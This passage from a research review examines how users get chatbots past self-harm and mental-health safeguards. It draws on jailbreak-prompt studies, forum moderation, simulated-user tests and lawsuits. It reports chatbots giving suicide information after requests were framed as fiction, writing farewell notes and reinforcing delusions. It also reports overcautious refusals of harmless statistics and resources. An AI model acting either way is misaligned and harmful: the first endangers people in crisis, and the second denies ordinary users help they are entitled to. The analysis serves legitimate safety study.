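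Shared prompts mattered much less on a model with weak safeguards. Dolly, an openly available model of the time, answered 86% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt and 87% with one.

Five of the 55 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. This figure measures how long the text was available, and a prompt can stay online long after it stops working because nobody has much reason to delete it. Still, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 fell only from 69% to 67% between the March and June versions, so old prompts probably did keep working for at least part of that time.

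The average success rate of the 55 prompts dropped to 10% with the version that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, and the most effective prompt's rate dropped to 48%. For 39 of the prompts (71%), fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded.

The model still answered about 42% of direct questions, so OpenAI had apparently not made it more careful about the subjects themselves. To find out what had changed, the researchers combined the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked with harmless questions, such as what one plus one is. The model refused those too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak prompt regardless of the question.

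Refusing every message that contains a long jailbreak prompt hardly affects ordinary users, because people rarely paste one in for a harmless task such as arithmetic. This kind of safeguard also requires no judgment about who is asking or why. But it does nothing about people who ask in their own words, including people in distress who have never seen a jailbreak prompt. The block also generalised poorly beyond the texts it had apparently been built to recognise.

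The average success rate of prompts from smaller groups also fell after the November update, from 64% to 16%, but three of these prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Someone who picks a prompt at random can expect the average success rate, while someone who follows other users' votes or tries several prompts gets closer to the rate of the best one still in circulation.

Shen and colleagues also tried adding separate filters to the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scored the model's answers, cut the average success rate by nine percentage points. Two other filters cut it by three and two points. Against the most effective prompt for each subject, OpenAI's classifier reduced success from 99% to 56%. On physical harm, it lowered the average from 60% to 41%. The researchers suspect that the filters missed so much because their training data covered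 too little. They give the example of an answer that suggested harmful content to create but contained nothing explicitly hateful, because it didn't write any of that content out.

### Lower rates on newer models

In *PrompTrend*, a later study, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) report far fewer successes. Between January and May 2025, they used automated programs to collect prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, 43% from Discord and 31% from Reddit. They ran these on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which have since had successors. Overall, 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, with rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

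This is about one-thirtieth of the 69% from 2023. Safeguards very probably did improve, but we can't tell by how much from these two numbers, because the studies measured different things.

Gasmi and colleagues' 2.0% is an average over 71 altered forms of each prompt. Some alterations may have helped a prompt, but others probably garbled it. Shen and colleagues calculated their 69% from prompts as people had posted them, taken from the groups that had spread most widely. They also attached every prompt to the same 390 questions and measured how often the models answered them without the prompts. The protocol in *PrompTrend* has no such control, so it can't show how much the prompts added.

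The scoring differs even more. *PrompTrend* labels ambiguous or partly compliant answers "neutral", and 44.9% of all answers fell into this category. Shen and colleagues scored every answer as either a success or a failure. If one in ten of the neutral answers counted as a success under their rule, the rate in *PrompTrend* would rise from 2.0% to about 6.5%. The true position of the two Claude 4 models is especially uncertain because well over half of their answers were neutral.

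A low average also hides many individual successes. With 198 prompts in 71 forms, each model received about 14,000 different texts. Roughly 84 of these (0.6%) worked on GPT-4.5, and more than 570 (4.1%) worked on Claude 4 Sonnet. A person needs only one that works, though finding it without automated testing would take patience.

Comparisons within *PrompTrend* are more reliable than comparisons with 2023 because the method stays the same. They don't show steady progress. OpenAI's newer models were harder to bypass than its older ones, but Anthropic's Claude 4 models were bypassed more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.3%) or Claude Haiku (0.9%). Gasmi and colleagues also found that prompts that worked on one model often failed on others, whereas the most effective prompts of 2023, written for ChatGPT, had worked on all six models. Some prompts still work across products. According to Axios'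 *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), a simple prompt that had drawn graphic images from ChatGPT also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot.

The researchers also scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for risk, taking into account possible harm, sophistication and how widely people had adopted it. None scored above 47, which they take as a sign that severe workarounds are rare in community forums. That may be right, but people who have found a severe workaround have the strongest reason to keep it out of forums that researchers can search. The collection is also hard to check, because the researchers give the number of unique prompts that qualified for scoring as 2,800 in one passage and 198 elsewhere.

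### When the hosts step in

Companies that run forums can also act against shared jailbreaks, as can those that run chatbots. In December 2025, Reddit banned its largest community dedicated to sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks. The community had more than 229,000 members by then, up from about 13,500 in late 2023, when Shen and colleagues collected prompts there. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, the notice that replaced the community cited Reddit's Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. Reddit did not explain in the notice how the community had broken the rule, and one user complained that members had received no warning.

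PiunikaWeb also reported that Discord servers were filling up with former members and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It named no servers and gave no numbers. The claim is plausible, since sharing had already moved between platforms in 2023 without any ban, but no published study appears to have followed the members after December 2025. Nobody outside these groups can say how many members joined another group, worked things out alone or lost interest.

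The 2023 data allow a rough estimate of what banning this community could have achieved then. Shen and colleagues collected 225 jailbreak prompts from it, or 16% of their total, so a ban would have left the other 84% online even if nobody had reposted anything. By 2025 the community was 17 times as large and may have supplied a larger share.

Banning a public forum affects people who come across it by chance more than people who are determined to find one. A large public community turns up in search results, and a curious teenager can read it without joining, whereas a Discord server usually requires an invitation. Closing the public forum therefore probably reduces casual exposure, but the committed members continue somewhere that chatbot companies and researchers find harder to watch. The companies would then lose some of the early warning they get from public posts. Whether the ban is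 worth that loss depends on how many people at risk learned workarounds by chance from the forum, which nobody has measured.

X instead changed its terms of service. From 15 January 2026, they count attempts to get around the platform's controls as misuse, naming jailbreaking and prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model will process). CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compared the new terms with those of 2024 and found no such wording in the earlier list of misuse. PiunikaWeb reported that users who break the rule could lose their accounts.

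The two measures cover different behaviour. Reddit closed a place where people published advice, mostly about another company's product. X's clause covers defeating controls on X itself, including the Grok chatbot, so a post on X about getting around ChatGPT might not break it. The clause gives X grounds to act against someone it catches, but it doesn't make a workaround harder to find or use.

Social media companies had already seen users adapt to restrictions on a sensitive topic. In 2012, Instagram began blocking searches for tags that promoted eating disorders, and some users switched to misspelled versions of them.

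The comparison with chatbots is limited. Community members have to recognise a substitute tag to find each other through it, so moderators who read the posts can learn it too. Someone who rewords a question to a chatbot needs only the chatbot to understand it, and may never use the same wording again. But a chatbot company sees every message, and its classifiers can assess meaning as well as spelling, so simply changing words is less likely to work.

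### Who reads the advice, and what they do with it

Posts show only what the people who post are doing, and most members of these communities don't post. In 2023, the 225 jailbreak prompts from the Reddit community came from 183 accounts. The community had about 13,500 members at the time, so more than 98% of them contributed none. Some of those members may have used the prompts every day, and others may have joined for the jokes. Many readers never join and so don't appear in member counts.

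*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of chatbot users in which 168 men and 60 women said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. About 14% of participants had wanted to explore what the chatbot could do, 13% had done it for entertainment, and 13% had wanted specific information; they could name more than one motive. Very new and very long-standing users reported jailbreaking more often than the rest.

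These answers suggest that much of the interest in workarounds is harmless curiosity, so a smaller share of the people who adopt a published workaround would be at risk. But the most important motive is wanting specific information, which could be anything from a film's plot to a lethal dose. Respondents may also be unwilling to admit that they were looking for a way to hurt themselves, so the survey can't rule out a small group with a serious purpose.

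Records of actual conversations do not depend on what people are willing to admit. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, assembled 2.2 million conversations from public datasets. Some came from ordinary chatbot users, others from a website that encouraged people to share their wildest ChatGPT conversations and from public chatbot-testing events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They compared jailbreak attempts with normal conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, and found that the attempts were hardly more complex. Length showed one of the largest differences, but a randomly chosen successful attempt is longer than a randomly chosen normal conversation only about 60% of the time.

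This fits the idea that many people need no special technique. It doesn't contradict the finding that published jailbreak prompts are unusually long, because people polish those prompts for others to copy. Most people who push a chatbot towards something it shouldn't write seem to use ordinary language.

The result may not apply well to sensitive topics because of how Creo and colleagues identified jailbreak attempts. They used automatic toxicity scores, which mainly detect insults, threats and obscenity. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's text scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the chatbot's text did too. By this rule, 36,288 conversations were successful jailbreaks and 73,941 were failed ones. An explicit love story might qualify even if the user wasn't trying to get around any safeguard. A calm, polite question about which medicines are dangerous together would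 count as normal, whatever the chatbot answered. The conversations that matter most for suicide or eating disorders are often like the medicine question.

In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, while the chatbots' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly remained so. Creo and colleagues credit updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and argue that defenders are not in an endless arms race because ordinary users don't invent ever more complex attacks. But Shen and colleagues found that shared prompts worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. Both results can be true if the update made the chatbot less offensive in everyday conversations but did little to stop ready-made jailbreak prompts. Creo and colleagues also call the balance fragile, since ordinary users could copy a sophisticated technique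 that a researcher had published.

Neither posts nor conversation datasets show what happened to the people involved. In the tests, a success meant that a model had answered. Nobody tracked whether people who read a forum post went on to use the prompt and were injured, and a person who came to serious harm would be among the least likely to return to the forum and report it. The number of prompts online therefore does not indicate how many people were hurt. Thousands of people may have copied a prompt for fun without any of them being harmed, and a person in despair may have got a dangerous answer with a sentence that nobody ever posted.

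## Controlled tests: what chatbots do when a risky request is presented as harmless

In a controlled test, researchers write the user's messages, so they know whether the person asking is supposed to be at risk, which is rarely clear from forum posts or conversation datasets. They can also ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times, or change only the purpose the user gives for a request. The weakness is that most of these tests use invented people.

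### Questions asked openly

Presenting a risky request as harmless only matters if the chatbot would have refused the plain question. For suicide, the best baseline is a study by Ryan McBain of the nonprofit research organisation RAND and his colleagues, published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions that covered statistics and policy, how suicide attempts happen, and requests for therapeutic advice. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, 13 psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated each question on a five-point scale for the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. McBain's team used the average ratings to sort the questions into five levels, from very low to very high risk.

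The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 attempts, and measured how often each chatbot answered directly. All three have had newer versions since.

None of the chatbots answered the very-high-risk questions, which asked how to make a suicide attempt succeed. One of the researchers calls this reassuring in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). The chatbots differed on high-risk questions. ChatGPT answered them directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, and answered one question about lethality all 100 times it was asked. Claude answered some of them. Gemini tended to decline questions of every kind, even one about how many Americans die by suicide each year.

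A chatbot that refuses a question 100 times in a row may still answer it on rare occasions. If it answered 1% of the time, it would still refuse all 100 times in more than a third of such tests. Three chatbots refused every question at that level, so a high failure rate is very unlikely. Even a low rate would matter, though, because OpenAI estimates that about a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

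Journalists at Live Science soon found such failures. In *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*, both chatbots responded to questions that the clinicians had placed at the highest risk level. Gemini's response is more surprising because it had declined so often in the study. The cause could be a different version of the model, earlier messages in the chat or chance, and an informal retest can't establish which.

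ChatGPT also made the opposite error, often withholding information that could help. HealthDay's *Chatbots Give Users 'Inconsistent' Info on Suicide, Study Finds* (2025) reports that it was reluctant to give therapeutic information, even when asked where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good online resources. Yet it answered most of the questions that clinicians considered high-risk. Making it stricter on every question would have reduced the dangerous answers but worsened the unhelpful refusals. Training it to refuse in line with the clinicians' risk ratings could have reduced both errors.

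Gemini was strict, but it was no better at matching its answers to the risk of the question. It revealed little in response to high-risk questions, but it was also of little use to anyone who wanted a national suicide statistic. One of the study's co-authors warned against this approach of refusing everything that mentions suicide.

The clinicians rated the questions, not the chatbots' answers. A direct answer to a high-risk question might contain a detail that helps someone die, or a figure from a public health report and a helpline number. The 78% is therefore the share of such questions that ChatGPT answered directly, and the share of answers that could have helped someone do harm was probably smaller.

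### A harmless purpose, topic by topic

In the same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested ChatGPT with requests, some of them disguised, and rated more than half of 1,200 responses harmful. In March 2026, it tested ten chatbots with CNN. A group that campaigns for stricter safeguards has good reason to choose scenarios in which a chatbot is likely to fail. That is a sensible way to find failures that a developer could fix, but the resulting percentage depends as much on the scenarios as on the chatbot.

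Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University tested eight chatbots in hundreds of conversations about 16 conditions, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and postpartum depression, according to *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* (Northeastern Global News, August 2026). Varying the topic makes their test more informative about disguised requests. Some prompts openly stated what a fictional user meant to do, while others hid it, for instance by presenting the request as research for a novel.

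Most of the chatbots withstood repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. In an earlier study, from 2025, Schoene and Canca had found safeguards on these two topics badly lacking. On the other topics, the safeguards mostly failed, in at least one case even though the prompt said the person concerned was a minor. The most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81%. Claude refused most often, and Grok did as well as the Claude Sonnet model.

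Claiming a harmless purpose didn't work on suicide, so the tactic can't defeat every safeguard. The test suggests that whether it works depends heavily on how much work the developer has done on the topic. This is fairly good news for developers, because they can train a model to keep refusing when a risky request comes with a false purpose, at least one that researchers have thought of. They apparently hadn't yet done so for most of the 16 conditions. Several of the companies have clear published policies on suicide and self-harm, but those policies don't explicitly cover many of the other conditions.

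Canca points out that some models were more cautious about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which she considers obviously more dangerous. As with ChatGPT in 2025, the chatbots' level of caution didn't match the level of danger.

Three products from different companies share the 81% figure, which is a little odd. The researchers may have counted conditions, since 13 out of 16 is 81%. In that case, one or two bad answers may have been enough to fail a whole condition. If they counted conversations, the rate for any single condition still rests on little evidence. Eight chatbots and 16 conditions make 128 combinations, so even 900 conversations would leave only about seven for each.

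Hiding the user's intent made all the chatbots more likely to fail. This finding is the most directly relevant to workarounds because it compares disguised prompts with open ones. However, Northeastern Global News does not report the size of the difference, and the overall failure rates combine both kinds of prompt.

People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In one conversation, the researchers told DeepSeek that a character in their novel wanted to hide her postpartum depression from her family and her doctor, and DeepSeek described how she might do it. A novelist would find that answer useful, since characters in novels often pretend to be fine, but a mother hiding her own depression could follow the same advice. Marking the answer as a failure assumes that the harm to the mother outweighs the loss to novelists who ask the same thing. The test doesn't measure whether that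 assumption is right, though it may well be.

### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

Schoene and Canca ran hundreds of conversations. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, ran more than 50,000 and published the results on 31 August 2026. It used 157 simulated users, which are language models playing people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them as difficult edge cases. The simulated users talked to 77 variants of models from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations contained more than a million messages, or about 20 each.

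Other language models scored every conversation for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined these with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line. Clinicians understand well how seven of the behaviours affect people in crisis. The other seven are exploratory, and their effects are less clear.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users reach human support much more often than earlier models. They also reinforced delusions and mania less often. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

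This is better evidence of progress than a comparison of separate studies, because Transluce tested old and new models with the same simulated users. But the new models vary widely, and the worst was about 18 times as likely as the best to reinforce a user's delusion. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, models from Chinese developers did worse overall and rarely directed users to human support.

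Models improved much less when the simulated user asked for help with a task. Recent models still wrote stories and joined in roleplay about suicide when details in the conversation suggested that the user was writing about their own death. In the few remaining cases where a model gave practical support for preparing to die, it often did so by helping with a farewell note. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, most models took on such tasks too readily when they should have detected the user's distress. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models are poor at detecting distress and continue to help.

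Transluce's simulated users revealed something about their state before they asked for the story, unlike the nurse, the novelist and the person at risk who send the same question in a new chat. The chatbot's answer didn't change in light of this. A better model could take such information into account without credentials or any other facts from outside the chat, but it would still miss people who reveal nothing.

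Many of the people in these conversations probably weren't disguising their requests, either. Someone who asks for a story about their own death may actually want the story. But creative requests are also one of the most common disguises, and a model that continues despite open signs of distress is unlikely to stop when someone hides them.

Transluce calls the creative writing a grey area. Some people may find relief in writing about a wish to die, and a chatbot that refuses may leave them alone with that wish. Others may use the writing to rehearse suicide. Schwettmann said a friend had shown her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, including a prediction of how Schwettmann would react. A clinician would want to know much more about the friend before deciding whether the chatbot should have stopped. Transluce has shown that the behaviour persists, but the harm it does has yet to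 be measured, though there is less doubt about the harm of farewell notes.

Axios reports that a model may tell the user to seek support and, in the same answer, supply the suicide-related writing or practical preparation the user asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply it without expressing concern. It still isn't a safe completion, because the answer contains the dangerous material and a reader in crisis can skip the advice to seek support.

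Answers that mix a helpline with harmful content make tests hard to compare. A grader who checks whether the chatbot mentioned a helpline will pass them, while one who checks for harmful content will fail them. Developers' own figures have the same problem if they count how often a model responded with support.

Most outside researchers test models through the developer interface, or API, which programmers use to build models into their own products. Ordinary users reach the model through an app that adds the company's other safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study the difference. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the apps. This matters for content filtering because it suggests that most of the protection in these conversations came from the model's training, and that the apps' other safeguards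 mainly added the banners.

The older models, GPT-4o and its contemporaries, are an exception. Their developers had already withdrawn them from the apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API. It acknowledges that they may have behaved differently in the apps that most people used.

### Risk that builds up over several messages

SIM-VAIL, an automated testing framework, scores each turn of a conversation separately, so it can show when the conversation went wrong, which a single overall score can't. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that developers from institutions including the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft AI published the framework in *Nature Medicine* on 7 August 2026. They created 30 simulated users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such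 as depression and psychosis, with six intents, or what the user wanted from the conversation. Each simulated user talked to nine consumer chatbots. There were 810 conversations in total, three for each pairing of user and chatbot, and none lasted more than ten turns.

An automated grader gave more than 90,000 ratings on 13 kinds of clinical risk. Serious risk appeared with almost every kind of user and in most of the chatbots, though less in the newer ones. It usually built up over several turns rather than in a single bad answer, as each reply went along with the user a little more than the last.

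A safeguard that judges one answer at a time is likely to miss risk that builds up over a conversation. Suppose a classifier acts at a score of 0.5 and ten successive replies score between 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier would not act, although a clinician who read all ten might be alarmed. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch this conversation but also many harmless ones. Scoring the whole conversation seems more promising, and it resembles what OpenAI describes when it trains a model to read a request in light of earlier distress.

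The kind of risk also depended on the user. Behaviour that generally seems supportive can be bad for some users. For example, reassurance comforts most people, but a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may seek it repeatedly, and each reassurance can strengthen the compulsion. A filter based on a list of forbidden content would miss this, because kind sentences would not be on the list.

Reducing one risk sometimes increased another. The blog post *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, by epachesky, quotes the researchers on changes that reduced openly harmful help "at the cost of promoting emotional dependence". A developer who tests only for dangerous instructions could make a chatbot worse for lonely users without noticing. The post names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best performer and Grok 4 as the worst, but both now have successors.

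Two tests that used dialogues written by clinicians rather than language models had similar results. Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and also tested how chatbots handled signs of disordered eating that the user presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. The eating-disorder scenarios are more relevant to workarounds. Someone with anorexia may sincerely describe starvation as discipline because of the illness, not to trick the chatbot.

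The other test came out in October 2026. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 dialogues and ran them on 25 models. In about 35% of the dialogues, the models recognised the distress but offered no helpline or other resource, according to *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, UA.News' summary of a TIME report. The models often stopped at an empathetic reply, and they did worse in long conversations. The TIME report, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), also describes chatbots as good at spotting distress and poor at referring people to help.

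This result and Transluce's finding that newer models connect people with human support much more often can both be right, because Transluce measured a change over two years, while Scale AI measured a level across 25 models, some of which were presumably weaker than others. A missing referral is also a different failure from a harmful answer. A user who has already received a helpline number twice may not need it a third time, and some may find the repetition dismissive. But referrals do seem to reach some people. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line said that people have already contacted the service after learning of it from a chatbot.

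All of these conversations were short. Ten turns, or 20 messages, take a few minutes to type, and OpenAI says safety training can weaken in much longer exchanges. If risk builds up within ten turns and models do worse in longer dialogues, the tests probably understate the risk to the heaviest users.

### Who plays the user and who marks the answers

Simulated users write clearly, stay until the test ends and reveal distress roughly where the script requires. Real people make typing errors, change the subject, leave for three days and come back in a different mood. Transluce tried to make its simulated users more realistic with data from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to an Axios newsletter, the two companies scanned a week of their users' chats and shared anonymised patterns but no conversations.

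The patterns presumably improved the simulation of people who talk openly about their mental health, but they may have helped less with those who hide it. A scan can only find conversations that the scanning system recognises, so it would miss someone who successfully presented a risky request as homework. The users who matter most for studying workarounds are therefore the hardest to simulate realistically.

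One alternative is to use real transcripts. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval, which gives a model messages from people who experienced psychological harm, together with the conversation that led up to them. The person can't react to the new model's reply, so the test can't show how the conversation would have continued. It also covers only people whose conversations reached researchers, and it concerns delusions, not requests for dangerous information.

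Another worry is that a language model that overlooks subtle distress as a chatbot may also overlook it as an automated judge, and a clinician can't check a million judgements by hand. Transluce compared its judges' decisions with human labels and released the transcripts so that others can do the same. Its judges found almost no answers that encouraged suicide, so they can't have often flagged innocent answers as doing so. They could still have missed harmful answers, especially subtle ones.

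Human grading adds uncertainty, particularly in the middle of the scale. The clinicians in the *Psychiatric Services* study judged risk from the question alone, and averaging their scores gave each question a single risk level whether or not they agreed. Graders who know that a simulated user is suicidal will also see the warning signs more easily than a chatbot that had to infer them, so a report's conclusion that the chatbot should have noticed the distress may partly reflect hindsight.

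Money and access could also have influenced the results. Scale AI and Mpathic tested products in a market where they do business, and Transluce relied on three of the companies it evaluated for special access. Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with them, so readers can judge the conditions. An advocacy group has no such ties, but it has a cause to promote. Reassuringly, groups with such different interests found much the same pattern: chatbots handle an open statement of suicidal intent fairly well, but handle a risky request that looks harmless less well. This shared finding is more trustworthy than any of the percentages, which come from different scenarios and definitions of failure.

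None of the percentages estimates how often real conversations go wrong. Transluce deliberately chose difficult cases, and every simulated user was in crisis. Signs of psychosis or mania are very rare in actual ChatGPT messages, so a model that reinforced delusions in 36% of Transluce's conversations would do so in only a tiny fraction of everyday ones. With enough users, that would still affect many people.

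### What the answer adds

A harmful answer does less damage if the person could have quickly found the same information elsewhere. To estimate the damage, a test would have to put the same questions to a search engine and give both sets of results to graders who don't know which is which. None of the large tests appears to have done this. Live Science briefly tried the comparison when it retested the chatbots, which showed that it is possible but didn't settle the result.

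Comparing chatbot answers with search results could considerably change how we interpret the *Psychiatric Services* study. Many of its questions asked for statistics that health agencies publish. If a search engine returns the same figures, a chatbot's refusal to give them mainly inconveniences students and journalists. A chatbot may still offer more than a search engine by gathering scattered details into one clear answer, or by answering follow-up questions that a web page can't.

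Search engines have no real equivalent to the longer conversations, in which a chatbot can write a farewell note in the user's own voice or grow more agreeable over ten turns. Chatbots probably add most to the danger in these conversations, where a list of forbidden facts would also be the least helpful.

The scoring in several of these tests also favours refusal. Schoene ranked Claude as the safest model because it refused most often, but a chatbot that refused every message would have ranked higher. Mpathic reduced this problem by scoring helpfulness as well as safety, and the low-risk questions in the *Psychiatric Services* study showed that Gemini was reluctant to answer anything. A test would have to include both real novelists and people posing as novelists to show whether a model that refuses the impostors also refuses the real ones.

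## Court and case records: how people at risk got past safeguards

Lawsuits over chatbots include cases in which people died, and the filings often quote the conversations that came before. But a filing gives only one side's account, and most of what is publicly known about these cases comes from allegations by families and states. OpenAI has admitted a little, and courts have made almost no findings about who was at fault.

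### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died. Their *Complaint* (2025) made seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They expanded it later that year in a *First Amended Complaint*.

The family alleges that in March 2025 Adam asked ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o, about suicide methods. ChatGPT answered, offered more help if the question was for a piece of writing, and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, it withheld an answer and gave crisis resources. Adam then claimed the question was for fiction, and ChatGPT answered. The family says he made his first attempt by the next morning, using what ChatGPT had told him.

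The Raines argue that ChatGPT taught Adam how to get around its safeguards. A milder reading is that its reply was meant to establish why he was asking, which can be sensible. But the reply named an acceptable purpose before he claimed one, so he didn't need a forum or a jailbreak prompt. According to the family, he had told the same chatbot eleven days earlier that he often fantasised about killing himself. Taking that statement into account would have given good reason to doubt his claim that he was asking about a character.

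Adam is open about his condition in most of the exchanges the family quotes. He writes that he is suicidal, reports further attempts and sends photographs of his injuries. If the quotations are accurate, the system mainly either missed the danger (false negatives) or detected it and did too little. The law firm Tyson & Mendes likewise understands the family to deny that this was a case of a user "jailbreaking" the AI.

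Of the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged for self-harm, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, so the choice of threshold would have greatly affected how many a filter caught. The family says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, a trend that a system scoring one message at a time would miss. The last photograph Adam sent, which they say showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0%.

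The Raines also rely on a claim that OpenAI's classifier detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because signs of suicidal thinking are so rare in everyday use that a classifier which never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time.

The family's original complaint described OpenAI's Model Spec as designed to prevent the harm that killed Adam. In the amended complaint, the family dropped that description and blamed OpenAI's rules themselves. The family says that OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content from July 2022, that the company replaced them in May 2024 with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation", and that it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025. If the rules allowed the conversations, Adam had fewer safeguards to get around.

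The rule changes are evidence, but they show less than the family claims. The 2022 guidelines covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a teenager describing how he feels. By the 2025 version, staying in the conversation had become official policy, but the guidelines still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so it should have withheld information about methods.

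### OpenAI's admission about long conversations

On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general and did not concede that this explained what happened to Adam, although the family says he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service by March 2025.

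The Raines support the admission with figures from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, a later model. As they read it, GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The longer test may also have contained harder questions, so length may explain only part of the drop.

The family uses the admission to argue that OpenAI knew its product failed in normal use. But it also calls the company's focus on long conversations a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule, and alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. The two explanations could both be true, but they call for different fixes. A safeguard that weakens during long conversations needs better training or a check on the whole conversation, while a permissive rule needs rewriting.

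### OpenAI's answer: misuse

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT about risk factors that dated back several years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI's lawyers contend he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings.

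OpenAI's filing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse and to unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use. OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. These ban asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth, according to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Storyboard18, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the terms forbid bypassing safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using the chatbot as the company had programmed it to work.

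The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The family accepts that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, and a hundred referrals are consistent with hundreds of flagged messages and a few very harmful answers. They disagree about how often Adam disguised his purpose. OpenAI says the family quoted selectively. The Decoder reports that the company has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't count the disguised requests or see how ChatGPT answered the rest.

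No ruling published in 2026 appears to decide whether OpenAI is responsible for Adam's death. OpenAI reports that a court has brought several similar California cases into a single proceeding, which does not determine whether any of the allegations are true.

### Other families and the states

In *Lacey v. OpenAI*, filed in November 2025, a father alleges that ChatGPT hesitated over a question from his 17-year-old son, then answered after the boy gave an everyday practical reason. The alleged workaround took no technical skill. As in the Raine case, the lawsuit accuses the chatbot of accepting a harmless explanation too easily.

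*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a suit over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida who had long role-played with a chatbot on Character.AI. Role-play was the product's ordinary use, so he didn't need to invent a fictional story to get past a refusal. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed. The judge found that the allegations, if true, could support those claims, but did not decide whether they were true.

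In another case, the family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 a federal judge ruled only that a separate state-court suit by his mother's estate was not reason enough to dismiss the case. The judge did not find that ChatGPT had caused either death.

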